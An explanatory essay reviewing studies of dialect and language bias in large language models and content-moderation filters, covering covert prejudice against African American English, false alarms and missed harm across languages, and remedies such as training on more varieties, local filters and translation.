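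To study the effect of training with human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had received it. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, GPT-3.5's top adjectives for African Americans scored 1.05, up from −0.22 for GPT-3. Its top adjectives for AAE scored −1.03, hardly different from GPT-3's −1.15. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to hide prejudice while leaving the covert kind in place. The results fit that conclusion, but one pair of models can't show that feedback always has this effect.

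### Does the prejudice persist in newer models?

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, found a similar pattern in 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. When a message was in African American English, the models were 15 points more likely to label it angry, 9 points more likely to label it toxic, and 31 points less likely to call its writer hireable. Yet names associated with Black people made every model slightly more likely to call someone hireable. Developers may have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see.

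The size of these dialect effects is uncertain. Törnberg used only 35 pairs of texts and made the AAE versions by systematically applying a list of dialect features, which can exaggerate the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found that stereotypes became stronger as these features became more frequent.

Kondapally and colleagues used a much larger set of paired tweets and also found bias in the three models they tested. All three rated the tweets in standard English as moderately more articulate. The differences mostly grew when a model was given both versions side by side, as it might be when ranking job applicants.

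Their results disagree with those of Hofmann and colleagues on one point. In side-by-side comparisons, naming the dialect increased bias in two of the three models. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found the same tendency with seven German dialects and ten models. They presented two writers to the models, either by showing a text from each or by stating that one writes in, say, Bavarian. The models then assigned the writers adjectives and recommended jobs, homes or courses for them. Where the two methods gave significantly different results, naming the dialect produced more bias in 70% of the adjective tests and 88% of the decision tests.

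Perhaps developers have trained models to be careful with statements about race but not with the names of dialects. If so, whether developers have worked on a prejudice matters more than whether the cue for it is stated or implied.

In Bui and colleagues' study, GPT-5 Mini reached the maximum score of 1.0 for "uneducated" with dialect texts. But the task forced it to assign every adjective to one of two writers, so a slight but consistent preference would produce the same score as a strong one. Still, the models were less biased against standard German with random errors than against dialect on every trait except friendliness, so unfamiliar spelling can't explain the whole effect. In decisions based on dialect texts, the larger model in a family was more biased in all 22 comparisons with a significant difference.

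Abdullah and Orji tried to separate prejudice about race from prejudice about prestige by testing two Nigerian language varieties. All ten of their models associated Nigerian Pidgin with worse qualities than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and offices, did better than American English when models judged a tenant but worse when they judged a neighbour or roommate, so prestige seems to protect speakers only in formal settings.

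These experiments measure how models judge people, while a chat model normally judges a request. The effect of AAE on refusals was small in the earlier tests, and Gemma reacted more to a stated identity than to dialect. Covert prejudice probably matters more when a company uses a language model to rate messages for anger or toxicity, because a biased rating can directly block a harmless message.

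### Does moderation judge words or conduct?

Sabadin and colleagues trace both exclusion and exposure to filters' reliance on vocabulary. They note that AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most training data, and argue that if filters misclassify even AAE, a shortage of data can't be the only problem.

Sabadin and colleagues' best example is a message in which the sender asks a 13-year-old not to tell their mother about a chat. An adult stranger who sends it may be isolating the child in order to abuse them, while an older sibling may be planning a surprise present. A filter that checks only the message cannot distinguish the two cases, because the words are identical. Requests for secrecy, demands for money and attempts to isolate someone occur in every language, so Sabadin and colleagues expect a system that detects such conduct to work more evenly across languages.

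They also cite tests of four hate-speech detectors on harmless sentences. The detectors handled ordinary swearing almost perfectly but were right only 18% to 40% of the time when people used a reclaimed slur about their own group, so they evidently hadn't learned that slurs can be harmless too.

In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues described earlier, 51 of the 55 combinations of filter and language performed reliably worse than native speakers. PolyGuard did especially badly on Arabic: it flagged 69% of the harmless cases, more than in any other language, and missed 15.9% of the hateful ones. In languages other than Arabic and Hindi, it missed at most 5.7% of hateful cases.

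Testers need to measure both false alarms and missed hateful messages, as one simple keyword filter shows. Its Hindi word list was in Hindi script, so it missed every hateful message in Hindi typed in Latin letters. It also raised no false alarms in that text, and by that measure alone it looked perfectly fair to people who write that way.

These results don't show that a filter based on conduct would do better, because Sabadin and colleagues didn't test one. They also have a commercial interest in the idea because of their ties to Tuteliq, which develops that kind of product. They acknowledge that judging conduct would still require knowledge of each language and would expose more of people's private conversations to analysis.

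### When wording is evidence of intent

A defender of word-based filters can reply that people choose their words for a reason. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) studied harmful prompts from Taiwan that Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter, had labelled safe. About 69% of them used a local style of internet question that sounds like idle gossip but often carries an insult. One example was a question about how many years it would take for gay people to die out now that they could marry. Readers who don't know the style may miss the hostility and see only a strange question about demography.

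Bayes' rule shows when wording should count:

odds of harm given the form = prior odds × P(form | harmful)/P(form | harmless)

If people are ten times as likely to use a phrase in harmful requests as in harmless ones, the phrase multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by ten. Someone who normally speaks AAE uses its grammar for recipes, homework and threats alike, so a missing "is" or habitual "be" should barely change those odds. A slur used to attack someone should raise them, because the speaker chose it for that purpose.

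Language mixing is a harder case, since some people may mix languages to get past safeguards. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 mixed Spanish–English requests from ordinary bilingual users, 100 of them harmful, and another 100 harmful ones from people trying to evade its filter. Mixing is then evidence of harm, because the evaders double the harmful share from 1% to about 2%. But a rule against mixed requests would turn away 9,900 harmless requests to stop 200 harmful ones, and the evaders could switch to another trick.

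Such a rule would also be discriminatory. It would penalize bilingual people for what a few others do, and they could avoid this only by giving up their usual way of writing. Landlords who hang up on callers with a certain accent do much the same thing. A developer could more easily justify a second automatic check that users never notice, as long as it doesn't raise the false-alarm rate for mixed requests. The concern about discrimination applies less to sentences in eight languages, because hardly anyone writes them for ordinary purposes.

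### Training on more varieties

The most direct remedy is to train models on harmful and harmless requests in more languages and dialects. Azime and colleagues did this with their prompts in ten African languages. They measured how well models sorted prompts into safe and unsafe using F1, a score that falls with both false alarms and missed harm. Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, improved from 75.5% to 86.8% in the African languages. It also began to refuse harmful requests properly where it had previously given garbled answers.

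Another small model, already adapted to African languages, improved mainly on the English versions of the prompts and became worse at naming the type of harm. Teaching the models to name the harm before answering improved Tiny Aya Earth's responses but made the other model's worse, so a developer can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

The test may also overstate how well the trained models perform. The training and test prompts describe different situations, but Grok 3 wrote both sets in English before translation, so the models may have learned Grok 3's style. F1 also combines missed harm and false alarms into one score, so it can't show which of them changed. The difference matters because some existing filters mostly missed harm in the African languages, while others mostly raised false alarms. Extra caution would reduce missed harm but make false alarms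 worse.

Labour is likely to be the largest cost. Each new language needs a team of its speakers to label prompts and check translations, and there are more than 7,000 languages. Computing is cheap by comparison, since Azime and colleagues trained a filter with 270 million parameters that was competitive with filters about 30 times its size. Some methods need less data. About 40 dialect examples fixed the false alarms in the image-filter experiment, and strengthening the harm signal inside a model took 64 examples per language.

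### Building filters locally

Chu and colleagues, at the research arm of the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom, built a filter for Taiwan rather than for many languages. They trained Llama Guard 3 further on 16,267 prompts from Taiwan, most of them real ones taken from conversations with a local chatbot and posts on a popular message board. The new filter, TWGuard, caught 94.0% of unsafe prompts in their test, up from 56.4%, and its false-positive rate fell from 2.6% to 0.2%. Selectivity therefore rose from about 54 points to 94, with improvements on both exclusion and exposure.

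The test was small and probably easy. It had 133 unsafe prompts and 532 harmless ones, and false alarms fell from 14 to 1. The prompts came from the same pool as the training data. The harmless ones were mostly messages that automatic tools had rated low in toxicity, so the test left out many of the harmless prompts that look unsafe and cause false alarms. About half of the unsafe prompts in the pool were variations written by another model. TWGuard also beat the original filter on a separate collection of real chatbot prompts (an F1 of 0.645 against 0.538), so its improvement was not limited to prompts from its own data pool.

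A local filter doesn't need much training data. A version trained on 1,078 examples caught 97.7% of the unsafe prompts, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. But slang changes quickly, so the filter needs regular updates.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as harmful. In strict mode, the Chinese filter Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 prompts in the test, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president, which Chu and colleagues treat as ordinary civic discussion. Local labellers corrected an outside standard here, but elsewhere they might write a majority's prejudices or a government's censorship rules into the filter. People from minority groups need a say in how prompts are labelled, because otherwise a local filter could exclude them more effectively than a foreign one.

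### Translating before judging

A developer could also translate every request into standard English and judge only the translation. This works with existing filters and keeps the user's dialect out of the text they check, much as blind marking hides a student's name.

Azime and colleagues provide indirect evidence that translating prompts into English could help. Most of the models they tested did better on the English versions of the prompts than on the African-language ones. A judge model gave Llama 3.1 8B a score of 76 out of 100 for handling risk in English and 32 in the African languages, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 99 and 97. But the English prompts were the originals. A real system would have to translate from Hausa or Wolof, and translation errors would lower the English scores.

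In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) had a model convert test questions into African American English (AAE) and back, and 93.7% of the questions kept their meaning. Real messages would probably be harder to convert, because the study's AAE was machine-made and left out spellings such as "dat".

Some errors would remove the facts that a safety decision depends on. The Chinese word "xífù" usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" elsewhere, so translating a message about violence at home could change who appears to be in danger. Misreading a habitual "be" in AAE could change how urgent a problem seems. Translating a Taiwanese gossip question literally could hide the insult in it.

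Translation can also make a harmless message look alarming. If a Hindi speaker asks what to do about a friend who "mera dimaag khata hai" (pesters me, literally "eats my brain"), a filter might flag the literal translation. How often such mistakes happen is an open question, but they would probably be most common in varieties with little training data, whose speakers most need the help.

Judging both the original and the translation is safer, but when the verdicts differ, the developer must decide whether to favour protection from exposure to harm or access. Suppose each check catches 80% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Blocking a request when either check flags it would catch 96% of harmful requests but also stop almost 10% of harmless ones. Blocking it only when both checks flag it would reduce false alarms to 0.25% but catch only 64%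 of harmful requests.

### The ethics of testing with dialect

Tests can harm the communities they are meant to help. Exaggerated dialect is disrespectful and can distort the results. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the web contains "Mock Ebonics", parodies of AAE written to ridicule its speakers. A model that reacts badly to exaggerated dialect may be reacting to its resemblance to those parodies, and might respond differently to real speakers.

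Researchers who use synthetic dialect to control the wording can still ask speakers of the dialect to check it. When Zhou and colleagues converted questions into AAE, native speakers preferred the new conversions about three times out of four to those of an earlier tool, which had relied heavily on phonetic spellings.

Writing and checking harmful prompts can distress the people who do it. Azime and colleagues had models write the first drafts partly to spare speakers this work. Their annotators gave written consent, received safety training and could take breaks or ask for support. They were paid more than the average daily wage in each country. Using machine drafts made the work less upsetting, but it also meant that the initial descriptions of harm in Ethiopia and Senegal came from a model. The researchers reduced this problem by asking local people to check whether the scenarios were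 plausible and culturally authentic, although reviewers are less likely to notice that a scenario is missing than to reject a bad one.

A dataset can also falsely link a community with harm. If most of its dialect prompts are harmful and most of its standard-language prompts are harmless, a filter trained on it will learn to treat the dialect as a warning sign. Each variety therefore needs harmful and harmless prompts in the same proportions and on the same topics. In a write-up, a phrase like "dialect jailbreak" describes ordinary speech as an attack, and a hurried developer might respond by restricting the dialect. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that repeating stereotypes about dialect speakers can spread them, but consider the risk worth taking to reduce the bias.

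Publishing every test prompt lets others check the results, but it can also help people get past safeguards, and the prompts may end up in the training data of future models. Sabadin and colleagues recommend keeping test sets out of training data, refreshing them regularly, and reporting who labelled the data and how those people relate to the community. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the harmless prompts and both error rates for every variety, and to share the harmful prompts only with researchers and developers who need them. Speakers of the variety should help decide what becomes public, because they will be harmed most if the results make companies suspicious of the way they write.
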